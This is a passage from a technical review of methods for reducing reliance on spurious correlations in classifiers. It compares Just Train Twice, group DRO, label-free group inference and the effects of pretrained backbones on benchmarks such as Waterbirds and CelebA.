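Delzer and Bender did include last-layer retraining and group DRO, but under much harsher conditions. Four of their five datasets have only 1,000 images for training and validation. The smallest group has eight training images and two validation images, so its validation accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Last-layer retraining that draws equally from four groups in such a training set can use at most 32 images. The networks also had no pretraining.

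They compared these two methods with three that use explanations of a model's decisions. The most consistently effective was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which works as follows:

1. Train a standard model.
2. Change each training image as little as possible until the model changes its answer.
3. Ask a teacher whether the image's true class has changed.
4. If it hasn't, add the altered image to the training set with its original label, and train again.

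Suppose a model associates dark watermarks with smiling. Darkening the watermark may change its prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling" even though the mouth is the same. The altered image is then added to the group of unsmiling faces with dark watermarks, which may have had few images or none.

Delzer and Bender found that the explanation-based methods generally outperformed last-layer retraining and group DRO. This is good evidence that methods needing balanced groups struggle when a group has only a handful of images, but weaker evidence that the explanation-based methods are better overall. In counterfactual knowledge distillation, a teacher gives the method many correct answers that its competitors don't get. The teacher is meant to be a human expert, but an unbiased model can take the expert's place in experiments. Group DRO also had to repair a model that had already learned the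 shortcut, whereas it normally trains the model from the start.

None of these newer studies repeats SubpopBench's main comparison, so they neither confirm nor overturn its ranking. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* also leaves out some results for methods that performed poorly or erratically even after extensive tuning. This is understandable in a paper about a new method, but it excludes the kind of failure that gave LfF its low average in SubpopBench.

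## How necessary are group labels?

Some methods need group labels for training. Group DRO, for example, uses them to raise the weight of the worst group. Other methods need them only for model selection on the validation set. Every study also needs them on the test set to calculate worst-group accuracy. Papers often say that a method works "without group labels" when it avoids them only in training.

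Group labels cost the most to collect for training data, because training sets are large. CelebA's training set, for example, is about eight times the size of its validation set. Several methods therefore try to guess which group each training example belongs to.

### Learning from a first model's mistakes

Just Train Twice gives extra weight to the training examples that a first, standard model got wrong. The first model trains for only a limited number of passes through the data, T, and its mistakes form the error set, E. With an extra weight of λ on these examples, the second model minimises

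λ Σ_(i in E) loss_i + Σ_(i not in E) loss_i.

On Waterbirds, the best settings were T = 60 and λ = 100. The figures in *Just Train Twice* imply that the error set had about 256 of the 4,795 training images:

| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share of weight, first model | Share of weight, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | about 4 | 73% | 13% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | about 68 | 4% | 23% |
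| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 1% | 16% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | about 135 | 22% | 48% |

The first model misclassified 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, as intended. But more than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, where the background matches the label. The model probably misclassified them because waterbirds are the rarer class. With the new weights, 75% of waterbirds and 64% of landbirds are on water, compared with 95% and 5% before, so the background is now only weakly correlated with the label.

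Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Using true group labels to give extra weight only to the two groups with misleading backgrounds resulted in an even lower accuracy, 75.9%. However, replacing each image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points. The method therefore seems to work by changing the group proportions, and it matters little which images it picks within a group.

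Class imbalance matters even more on CelebA and CivilComments. About 85% of the images in CelebA's error set show blond people. On CivilComments, toxic comments make up about 11% of the training data but about 96% of the error set, so Just Train Twice does almost the same thing as upweighting toxic comments. The paper acknowledges that balancing the classes also works well there.

### When the mistakes are a poor guide

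As the slow cues in SpuCoSun showed, Just Train Twice works less well when the first model relies less on the spurious attribute. Garg and colleagues derive a formula that shows how much this matters. Let ρ be the share of examples in which the attribute agrees with the label, and ε the share in which the model's answer departs from the attribute. The share of minority examples in the error set is then

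(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

When ρ = 95%, as in Waterbirds, minority examples make up 72% of the error set if ε is 2%, 17% if ε is 20%, and 5% if ε is 50%, which is no better than picking examples at random. The actual Waterbirds error set was about 46% minority images.

MultiNLI is a harder case because few sentences contain a negation word, so most of the first model's mistakes have other causes. The error set contained roughly 60,000 of the 206,175 training pairs, and only 2.2% of those errors came from the worst group. Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 72.6%, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

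The length of the first round of training, T, also matters. Training for too long lets the network memorise the exceptions, which shrinks the error set, while training too briefly makes its mistakes less informative. On Waterbirds, values of T from 40 to 60 worked well, but accuracy fell outside that range. Taghanaki and colleagues point out that the method stops being useful when the first model is highly accurate, because too few mistakes remain.

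Wrong labels are another danger, since when a model correctly recognises a mislabelled bird, its image ends up in the error set. Waterbirds has about 70 training images of landbirds labelled as waterbirds, most of them on water. Some of these may be among the 135 "waterbirds on water" above, in which case the second model is trained on their wrong labels at 100 times the usual weight.

On Waterbirds, updating the error set during the second model's training hurt worst-group accuracy, which was 88.6% with updates every 50 passes but only 77.1% with updates every 10. A related method, CVaR DRO, trains at each step on a fixed share of the examples, those with the highest loss, and it reached only 75.9%. Waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the examples it selected, varying during training, compared with a steady 19% of the error set in Just Train Twice.

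### Clustering features and searching for a split

GEORGE, which Sohoni and colleagues introduced in 2020, infers groups from a standard model's features instead of its mistakes. It clusters the features of the examples in each class, treats the clusters as groups, and trains with a robust method such as group DRO. If waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water have clearly different features, the clusters will match the real groups. But someone has to choose the number of clusters, and Taghanaki and colleagues note that too few can hide a small group, while too many can reduce overall accuracy.

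EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) starts from a trained model and searches for a division of the data that exposes its shortcut. It looks for the split with the largest value of

Σ_e [dR_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1]²,

where f is the model's output, w is a number that multiplies every output, and R_e is the loss on part e of the data. The derivative is large if the model is much too confident, or not nearly confident enough, on that part.

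If the model relies on the background, it could lower its loss by being more confident on images whose background matches the label and by reversing its answers on the others. Putting these two kinds of image in separate parts therefore gives a large penalty. Combined with the class labels, the split recovers the four Waterbirds groups, which group DRO can then use. Like Just Train Twice, EIIL reveals little about the groups if the first model doesn't rely on the shortcut.

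### Labels matter most for model selection

Most of these methods still need group labels on the validation set. *Just Train Twice* tested three methods that use no training labels, choosing their settings first by worst-group validation accuracy and then by average validation accuracy. The table gives the resulting worst-group accuracies on the test set:

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
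|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

Without group labels on the validation set for tuning, Just Train Twice's worst-group accuracy on CelebA falls by half, to below the 47.2% that standard training reaches when tuned with those labels. Tuning for average accuracy instead typically led to longer training and weaker penalties on large parameters, so the network could memorise more.

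The number of labels can be quite small. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, or 119 images, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many. On CelebA, it reached 82.2% with 993 images. A sample that small should contain only about nine blond men, which makes the choice of settings very noisy, so luck probably contributed to this result.

Idrissi and colleagues studied the question more thoroughly. For each of seven methods on four datasets, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each five times, and chose among them using group labels on the validation data. They then measured how much worst-group accuracy fell, on average, when they chose by average accuracy instead.

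| Method | Labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Loss when tuned for average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 15.6 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% | 19.7 |
| Resampling, classes | No | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% | 13.1 |
| Discarding, classes | No | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% | 24.4 |
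| Resampling, groups | Yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 17.2 |
| Discarding, groups | Yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 14.9 |

On average, class resampling scores 2.1 points higher than Just Train Twice, and group discarding scores only 1.7 points lower than group DRO. Group DRO's lead comes from MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for that dataset because negation words are a useful cue for only a small part of it.

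Group labels help much less in training than in model selection. Switching from class resampling to group resampling adds 2.2 points, while losing the validation labels lowers the score by 10 to 24 points. CelebA results for standard training also show how much selection matters. Standard training scores 79.7% here and 47.2% in *Just Train Twice*, although both studies tuned it for the worst group. The earlier study tried only three pairs of learning rate and penalty, so much of the apparent advantage of Just Train Twice on CelebA may have come from a poorly tuned baseline.

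### Selecting by the worst class

Average accuracy is not the only score available to someone without group labels. Yang and colleagues compared several ways of deciding when to stop training. For each one, they measured how far worst-group test accuracy fell below that of an oracle, which always picks the stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy. The losses are in percentage points:

| Stop when this is highest | CelebA | CheXpert | CivilComments | MIMIC-CXR | MIMICNotes | MetaShift | Average |
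|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Mean of the class accuracies | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| AUC | 12.2 | 10.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 8.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 13.7 | 5.1 | 19.9 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

Selecting models by worst-class accuracy requires only class labels and loses just 1.8 points on average, compared with 15.0 when selecting by overall accuracy. This greatly weakens the case that validation group labels are essential. The large losses that Idrissi and colleagues measured come from selecting by average accuracy, which is a poor criterion even when group labels are unavailable.

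Selecting models by worst-class accuracy works on CelebA because the smallest group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class. Worst-class accuracy doesn't measure accuracy on blond men well, since they are only 6% of the blond people in the validation set, and raising accuracy on them by 50 points would raise accuracy on the blond class by only 3. But a model that rarely predicts "blond" does badly on both blond women and blond men, and worst-class accuracy rules it out. On MetaShift, where cats and dogs are about equally common, selecting by worst-class or overall accuracy makes little difference.

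Selecting models by worst-class accuracy should fail when a shortcut predicts both classes well. Suppose the two classes are equally common and the background matches the label in 95% of both the training and the validation images. A classifier that uses only the background has a worst-class accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. It would be selected over a much better classifier with 90% accuracy in every group. CXRMultisite is a real example, because the hospital alone predicts the label with about 90% accuracy for both healthy and sick patients.

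Waterbirds avoids this problem only because its validation set has balanced backgrounds. The background-only classifier would score 50% on both classes there, so worst-class accuracy would reveal its failure. Someone had to know the backgrounds to balance them, so the validation set contains group information even when nobody uses the group labels.

Balanced backgrounds may also have helped in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group* (2023). The paper reports that retraining the last layer on class-balanced data reaches 94% of the worst-group accuracy of retraining it on group-balanced data, averaged over four datasets. Without class balancing, it reaches 76%.

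Individual methods can also lose much more than the average of 1.8 points. In their main comparison, Yang and colleagues report that Just Train Twice had a worst-group accuracy of 66.0% on CelebA with validation group labels and 48.3% without them, even though they selected models by worst-class accuracy in the second case. The 66.0% figure varied a lot between runs, so the true loss may be smaller.

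### Methods that use no group labels before the final test

A few methods use no group labels in either training or model selection. One, by Tsirigotis and colleagues, predicts the spurious attribute and uses those predictions for both. It did well on unseen combinations of shape and colour.

XRM, which Pezeshki and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains two networks on separate halves of the training data. Each network classifies the half it did not train on, and its confident mistakes indicate the groups. Neither network can have memorised the images it classifies, so XRM avoids a weakness of Just Train Twice.

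*MaskTune* trains a model without identifying the groups. Taghanaki and colleagues first train a standard model, then use a heatmap to find the parts of each image that influence it most and cover them up. They train the model for one more pass on the covered images, so that it has to rely on other parts of the image. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA reached 78.0%, compared with 55.0% for the best of the other label-free methods in their table. On their corrected version of Waterbirds it was 86.4%, compared with 80.8% for standard training. However, if the heatmap picks out the bird, the extra training pushes the model towards the background.

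Garg and colleagues' method, which sorted skin lesions into "easy" and "hard" branches, builds the groups into the network as a tree with a separate classifier for each branch. They select models by the lowest validation accuracy among the branches, in place of worst-group accuracy. The hard branches captured 74% of waterbirds on land, 82% of landbirds on water and 73% of blond men.

The table compares these results with those of methods that use more labels. All scores except ProME's come from Garg and colleagues, who took many of them from earlier papers.

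| Method | Use of group labels before the final test | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 63.3% | 40.3% |
| GEORGE | None | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| ExMap (clusters heatmaps) | None | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| Garg and colleagues' tree | None | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| Just Train Twice | Selection | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| EIIL | Selection | 87.3% | 81.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | Fitting the last layer, selection | 92.1% | 86.9% |
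| ProME | Fitting the last layer, selection | 93.1% | 89.3% |
| Group DRO | Training, selection | 90.7% | 89.3% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the best label-free methods now match or beat methods that need validation labels for selection. However, the tree's gain comes with a lower average accuracy on CelebA, 88.4%, which is about seven points below standard training's. Developers of label-free methods may also benefit from labels indirectly, because they can see a method's worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds and drop the ideas that lower it.

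Garg and colleagues say their method requires the small groups to be harder to learn than the large ones, and accuracy on the branches to track accuracy on the real groups. Class imbalance can undermine both conditions. The easy landbird branch contained 92.3% of the landbirds shown on land. If the rest went to the hard branch in training, that branch would contain about 270 landbirds on land and roughly 150 on water.

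*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains its network without group labels but uses them afterwards, so it is not a label-free method. It computes an average feature vector for each class and measures how much closer each example is to its own class's average than to the other's. It then splits the training data at the median of this measure and penalises differences in performance between the two halves. After training, it refits the last layer of several saved versions of the network on validation data balanced by group label, and keeps the version with the best worst-group validation accuracy.

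Much of the accuracy seems to come from the labels used in that last stage. A median split can at best double the share of minority examples in one half, which on Waterbirds would mean a rise from 5% to 10%. In one comparison, worst-group accuracy was 78.9% when the split came from the network being trained and 69.0% when it came from a fixed reference network. After Wang and colleagues refitted the last layer, the scores were 90.3% and 90.6%. ProME reached 78.7% on CivilComments, 6.5 points above the best earlier result in its table. But Izmailov and colleagues had already reported 78.8% from refitting the last layer of a standard model, though they may have used different groups.

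### Why some outside information is necessary

All the label-free methods rely on some assumption about what a shortcut looks like, usually that a network learns it first. Without such an assumption, the task is impossible, even when the correlation is weaker than in the version of Waterbirds with two empty groups. If every object has a shape and a colour, and each agrees with the label in 90% of examples, independently of the other, then the training data are the same whether the label is meant to describe the shape or the colour, so they can't reveal which feature is spurious.

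A classifier that always follows the shape has a worst-group accuracy of 90% in the first world, but in the second its accuracy is 0% on groups where the shape is misleading. A classifier that always follows the colour has the reverse results. One that guesses whenever the two disagree gets 45% in both worlds. No classifier can exceed 50% worst-group accuracy in both. More data would not help, because the data would look the same in either world.

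Group labels work because whoever defines the groups has already decided which attribute should not matter. Methods that train without these labels can rely instead on the assumption that shortcuts are easy to learn, but it may be wrong. If the bird were easier to learn than the background, Just Train Twice would give extra weight to images in which the bird is hard to recognise, and GEORGE might divide waterbirds by species.

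Data from several sources can also help, provided that the sources differ in the right way. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure how much the spurious features vary between sources by a number γ. If γ is zero, it can be impossible to identify the stable features even with unlimited data. Two hospitals that put coloured patches beside the same kinds of lesion, equally often, would provide no evidence that the patches are irrelevant. When the sources do differ, and in enough directions, the number of examples needed from each source in one idealised model is proportional to

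k(d − k) / (|E| γ²),

where d is the number of feature dimensions, k is how many of them are stable, and |E| is the number of sources. Doubling γ reduces the requirement by a factor of four, while doubling the number of sources only halves it. A few very different hospitals can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

Even then, finding the stable features may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which an exhaustive search would succeed with a reasonable amount of data but no efficient algorithm would, assuming a related search problem is as hard as they suppose. These are worst cases, and nothing suggests that Waterbirds or CelebA is one of them.

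## How much do pretraining and the backbone matter?

Pretraining also gives a model outside information, so a backbone that can already recognise birds has less to learn from the 4,795 Waterbirds training images than one trained from scratch. Most studies of Waterbirds and CelebA use the same backbone, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues described this choice as near-universal in 2022, and Yadav and colleagues still used it for all their experiments in 2026. Using the same backbone makes methods easier to compare but leaves open whether their ranking would hold with another network.

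### One method, many backbones

Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA, and 40 each on the satellite images and chest X-rays. They used standard training throughout and varied the architecture, size and pretraining. They then refitted each model's last layer on validation data, balanced by group except for the X-rays. The best results came from ConvNeXt, a modern family of convolutional networks, pretrained on ImageNet-22k. This larger version of ImageNet has about 22,000 classes instead of 1,000. The table gives worst-group accuracies after refitting:

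| Dataset | ResNet-50 | Best ConvNeXt | A ConvNeXt never trained on the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.1% | 97.2% | 94% |
| CelebA | 89.4% | 92.2% | 88.3% |
| Satellite images | 41.6% | 50.6% | – |

On Waterbirds, the better backbone adds six points. Switching the ResNet-50 from standard training to group DRO changed the refitted score by only about one point.

More surprisingly, the last column shows that a ConvNeXt not trained on the Waterbirds training set reached 94% with a linear classifier fitted to the validation images. Training the same backbone on Waterbirds raised this only to 94.3%. Izmailov and colleagues point out that ImageNet-22k's classes include many of the Waterbirds species, so the network had already learned to tell them apart. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be a primary measure of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining. This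 seems right, since a new training method can add almost nothing to what such a backbone has already learned about birds. CelebA is a somewhat better test, because training on it improved the features of every model they tried.

On every dataset except the X-rays, models with higher average accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after refitting, and the relation was nearly linear. Before refitting, the relation was still linear on the satellite images but less regular on Waterbirds and CelebA. The highest worst-group accuracy on CelebA before refitting was 51%, from a ResNet-101 whose average accuracy (95.5%) was below that of the largest ConvNeXt (96.2%). Comparing backbones without refitting therefore partly measures how each model's last layer happened to weight its features.

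### Supervised, self-supervised and random starts

To isolate the effect of pretraining, Izmailov and colleagues kept the ResNet-50 architecture and changed only its starting weights. They compared random weights, weights from supervised training on ImageNet, and weights from three self-supervised methods trained on the same images (DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins).

Supervised pretraining gave the best features overall, with the self-supervised methods close behind. Networks trained from scratch were not competitive on Waterbirds or the satellite images. They also came last on CelebA, but by much less. CelebA has about 34 times as many training images as Waterbirds, which probably helps, though pretraining was still needed on the satellite dataset, which has about 77,000. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) also found that shortcut learning was worse in networks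 trained from scratch than in fine-tuned ones.

The choice of pretrained model matters for text too. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports much higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI with DeBERTa-v3, a newer language model, than with the usual BERT.

### Are vision transformers more robust?

A convolutional network builds up its view of an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, compared transformers with BiT, a family of convolutional networks based on ResNet. These are their worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds with standard training:

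| Network | Parameters | Pretrained on ImageNet | Pretrained on ImageNet-22k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, base | 86 million | 44.6% | 89.3% |
| Transformer, small | 22 million | 46.7% | 85.5% |
| BiT, large | 211 million | 60.3% | 80.5% |
| BiT, small | 24 million | 63.5% | 75.1% |

The transformers are about 10 points ahead with the larger pretraining dataset and about 16 points behind with the smaller one. Ghosal and colleagues concluded that transformers are more robust if they have enough pretraining. They also placed each bird on both a water and a land background and checked whether a correct answer stayed the same. The best transformer was consistent on 93.9% of pairs and the large BiT on 92.9%, a far smaller difference than in the table. But that test used all 11,788 CUB birds, including those in the training set.

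Later results don't support a general advantage for transformers. Izmailov and colleagues' ConvNeXt scored 88.9% on Waterbirds before they refit its last layer, nearly matching the best transformer's 89.3%. BiT was simply an older convolutional design.

Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, ran a better-matched comparison of eight networks with 20 to 30 million parameters, all pretrained on ImageNet and tuned over the same grid of settings. The best transformer, Swin-T, had a worst-group accuracy of 52.1%, and the best convolutional network, ConvNeXt V2-T, had 51.9%. Accuracy varied much more within each family, falling to 43.6% for the weakest transformer and 34.4% for the weakest convolutional network, ResNet-50. Tuning also mattered, since a small DeiT transformer scored nearly five points higher than in the earlier comparison. All these scores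 are low for Waterbirds, perhaps because the researchers avoided overfitting to study privacy attacks. They are therefore more useful for comparing networks than for estimating what each can achieve.

In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025), by contrast, transformers relied most on the cue, a small white patch whose position gave away the class. This result may reflect the choice of cue more than a general weakness of transformers. A transformer receives an explicit code for each image patch's position, and Shrestha and colleagues had already found that giving a convolutional network pixel coordinates made it rely more on position. The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters, can also bias a comparison. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, transformers had lower error rates with AdamW and convolutional networks with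 SGD, so a study that uses the same optimiser for both favours one architecture.

On Waterbirds, neither transformers nor convolutional networks have a clear advantage when pretraining, size and tuning are similar. Transformers' early lead came from comparisons with older convolutional networks and depended on the larger pretraining dataset.

### Larger models need balanced classes

The 2020 study of model size found that wider networks did worse on small groups when they could fit all the training data, but it didn't fine-tune whole pretrained networks. LaBonte and colleagues did, using six sizes of ConvNeXt V2 for images and five sizes of BERT for text, ranging from 3.4 to 101 million parameters.

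With a suitable form of class balancing, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. The gain reached 12 points among models that fitted the training data perfectly and 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable kind, larger models did no better or did worse, with the most severe harm on CivilComments. This fits the collapse seen earlier, in which networks memorised rare examples that balancing had repeated too often, since a larger network can presumably memorise them more easily.

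Practitioners can choose a suitable balancing method without group labels, at least on these benchmarks. For one size of each model, LaBonte and colleagues showed that selecting by worst-class validation accuracy gave the same method as selecting by worst-group accuracy on all three datasets with imbalanced classes.

The benefit also depends on the architecture. In the same experiment with ResNets, balancing made extra size more useful on Waterbirds. On CelebA, it raised scores at every size, but larger ResNets gained no more than smaller ones. Besides having more parameters, a larger pretrained model has usually learned better features in pretraining, which may explain much of the difference from the 2020 results.

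### Changing the CLIP backbone

CLIP is available with several backbones. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, compared methods on two of them, a ResNet-50 and a much larger transformer called ViT-L/14. Both stayed frozen while the methods trained small additions, usually a linear classifier. Their own method, PPA, first removes the directions that correspond to the class names from the image features and trains a classifier on what is left. This classifier has to rely more on the background, so its mistakes help to identify the small groups. A second classifier then learns to predict these groups, with a correction for their sizes. The table gives worst-group accuracies:

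| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | No | 54.2% | 26.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| Standard linear probe | No | 7.9% | 65.9% | 11.9% | 28.3% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 61.7% | 83.6% | 60.2% | 75.6% |
| PPA | No | 84.3% | 87.2% | 91.1% | 90.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | Yes | 73.2% | 89.7% | 80.0% | 85.6% |
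| Group DRO | Yes | 75.1% | 90.8% | 84.1% | 88.3% |

Replacing the ResNet-50 backbone with ViT-L/14 raises group DRO from 75.1% to 90.8% on Waterbirds. With ViT-L/14, the last three methods in the table are within four points of each other, so researchers who tested their own method with ViT-L/14 and competing methods with the ResNet-50 could easily credit their method with a gain that came from the backbone.

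The ranking of methods also changes with the backbone. On Waterbirds, PPA is nine points ahead of group DRO with the ResNet-50 and almost four points behind with ViT-L/14. PPA depends much less on the backbone than a standard probe does. Across the five CLIP backbones that Zhu and colleagues tried, PPA ranged from 83.5% to 87.2% and the standard probe from 7.9% to 66.5%.

### Why zero-shot CLIP can still fail

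Zero-shot classification uses no examples from the benchmark. CLIP encodes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and picks the sentence whose features are most similar to the image's. It therefore can't learn the 95% correlation in the Waterbirds training set, yet CLIP with ViT-L/14 misclassifies most of the worst group.

The backbone can bring a correlation from pretraining, because web photographs of waterbirds mostly show water. The class name makes this worse because "waterbird" contains the word "water" and covers everything from puffins to pelicans, so the prompt may match a lake almost as well as a gull. MetaShift's classes, "cat" and "dog", don't refer to a background, and the same backbone scored 93.2% zero-shot on that dataset's worst group.

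In *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to classify the background of Waterbirds images instead of the bird. ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy was 72.0% for background, compared with 43.2% for bird type. They then used the predicted backgrounds as group labels to reweight training, which raised worst-group accuracy for bird type to 86.5%. This method doesn't require background labels, but someone must still suspect that the background is the problem.

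The features also contain information about the bird, since group DRO gets 90.8% by training a new classifier on them. The weak step is matching the image to the sentence. Cropping the image to its main object helps somewhat. *A²* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) used a second network to find that object and gave only that part of the image to OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. Zero-shot accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group rose from 46.9% to 64.5%.

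Zero-shot scores also vary a lot between papers. For ViT-L/14 on CelebA, Zhu and colleagues report 27.0% and Jiang and colleagues report 82.9%. Differently worded descriptions are a likely reason, because Zhu and colleagues got 66.9% when they added gender to theirs. On Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 is far worse than the ResNet-50 in one paper and slightly better in the other. These results don't establish that larger CLIP models are less robust.

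### DINOv2 and newer backbones

DINOv2 learned from images alone, without labels or captions. Rammohan and colleagues tested its smallest and largest versions, with 21 million and 1.1 billion parameters, and compared them with zero-shot OpenCLIP. The Spawrious column is the hard many-to-many split, and all figures are worst-group accuracies:

| Backbone and classifier | Waterbirds | Spawrious | MetaShift, cats and dogs |
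|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small, linear probe | 72.7% | 25.0% | 56.0% |
| DINOv2, giant, linear probe | 92.8% | 52.4% | 76.8% |
| DINOv2, giant, last-layer retraining | 96.4% | 73.9% | 74.2% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 46.9% | 82.1% | 88.8% |

The giant model nearly solves Waterbirds with an ordinary linear classifier and no group labels, but the same method gets barely half of the worst Spawrious group right. OpenCLIP does better on Spawrious than on Waterbirds. It never trains on Spawrious, so it can't learn which breeds appear in which settings in that dataset, and a breed name like "labrador" isn't associated with deserts.

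Larger DINO models do better without focusing more of their attention on the bird. In DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the smallest model tested put 76.7% of its last layer's attention inside the box around the bird, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model put 57.7% there. When Rammohan and colleagues used a small DINOv2 to select which parts of the image to keep and the giant one to turn them into features, accuracy rose from 92.8% to 95.3% on Waterbirds and from 52.4% to 64.6% on Spawrious. The large model's advantage therefore seems to come from richer features, and it still benefits from having the background removed.

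Fine-tuning DINOv2 can help or hurt. Aniraj and colleagues found that it raised a mid-sized model's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 88.5% to 95.8%. But when they trained the model to name all 200 CUB species and tested it on birds with misleading backgrounds, fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 68.4%, even though accuracy on ordinary photographs rose by more than two points. Waterbirds has only two classes, and the backbone's pretrained features already represent birds well, so learning a little about the background apparently does little harm. Similar species are harder to tell apart, and the habitat in a natural photograph helps identify them.

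Newer pretraining doesn't always improve robustness either. When Zaazou and Thomas classified vehicles in NICO++ photographs, SigLIP 2 gave similar results to the older CLIP. On ImageNet-9, Aniraj and colleagues list a background gap of 6.0 points for DINOv2, larger than the roughly 4.6 points for a transformer of the same size trained only on ImageNet.

### Removing the shortcut or leaking the test?

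Even with strong pretraining, a network's features encode the background. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds and fitted a last layer to predict the background instead of the bird. Worst-group accuracy was 91.4%, about as high as for predicting the bird. A good backbone represents both, with bird features strong enough for a classifier to use.

Pretraining can add shortcuts. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) varied how strongly an image's content correlated with its JPEG compression or the camera that took it. Stronger correlations in training made both transformers and convolutional networks more sensitive to the traces that compression and cameras leave in images. Waterbirds has no groups for cameras or compression, so its scores wouldn't reveal this dependence.

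Pretraining might expose the backbone to a benchmark's content in two ways. In the milder case, the backbone has learned the same species from other photographs. This is ordinary transfer, and it would help a real bird classifier just as much. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) describes Waterbirds and ImageNet-9 as relatively close to the pretraining data. High scores on them are therefore weak evidence about performance on tasks further from that data, such as reading X-rays.

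The backbone may also have seen the test photographs themselves, which would be more serious. Zhang, Pang and Mauw note that CUB overlaps with ImageNet, so they trained their Waterbirds models from scratch for their experiments on privacy guarantees. They know of no such overlap for CelebA. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images, so outsiders can't check them for CUB photographs. Seeing the original CUB photograph in training could make the bird easier to recognise, even though the original doesn't include the background pasted in for Waterbirds.

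Label errors are another problem with very high Waterbirds scores. Roughly 43 of the 642 test images labelled "waterbirds on land" show landbirds. A score of 97.2% on this group allows only 18 errors, so the model must have classified at least about 25 of those landbirds as waterbirds. Part of the improvement from 91% to 97% may therefore come from fitting wrong labels better.

The satellite images are better evidence that pretraining itself helps, because they look little like ImageNet photographs and the network has to learn most of the relevant features from the task. A stronger backbone still raised worst-group accuracy on these images from 41.6% to 50.6%, although it misclassified about half the images in the worst region.

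## Do the benchmarks agree with one another?

Bell and colleagues tested whether the best method on Waterbirds is a sensible choice for a new dataset by correlating methods' worst-group accuracies across the datasets in SubpopBench. Accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and those on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. Last-layer retraining, for example, was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++. Bell and colleagues found similar disagreements among the WILDS datasets.

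### How much of the disagreement is real?

Bell and colleagues used scores from the SubpopBench setting that provides group labels for both training and validation. In the setting without group labels, Yang and colleagues report that last-layer retraining was the best method on both Waterbirds (89.0%) and NICO++ (38.0%). The table gives the correlation between the two datasets, calculated from the published scores. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no linear relation and −1 means perfect disagreement.

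| Setting | All methods | Without last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Group labels for training and validation | −0.15 | +0.18 |
| No group labels | +0.39 | −0.12 |

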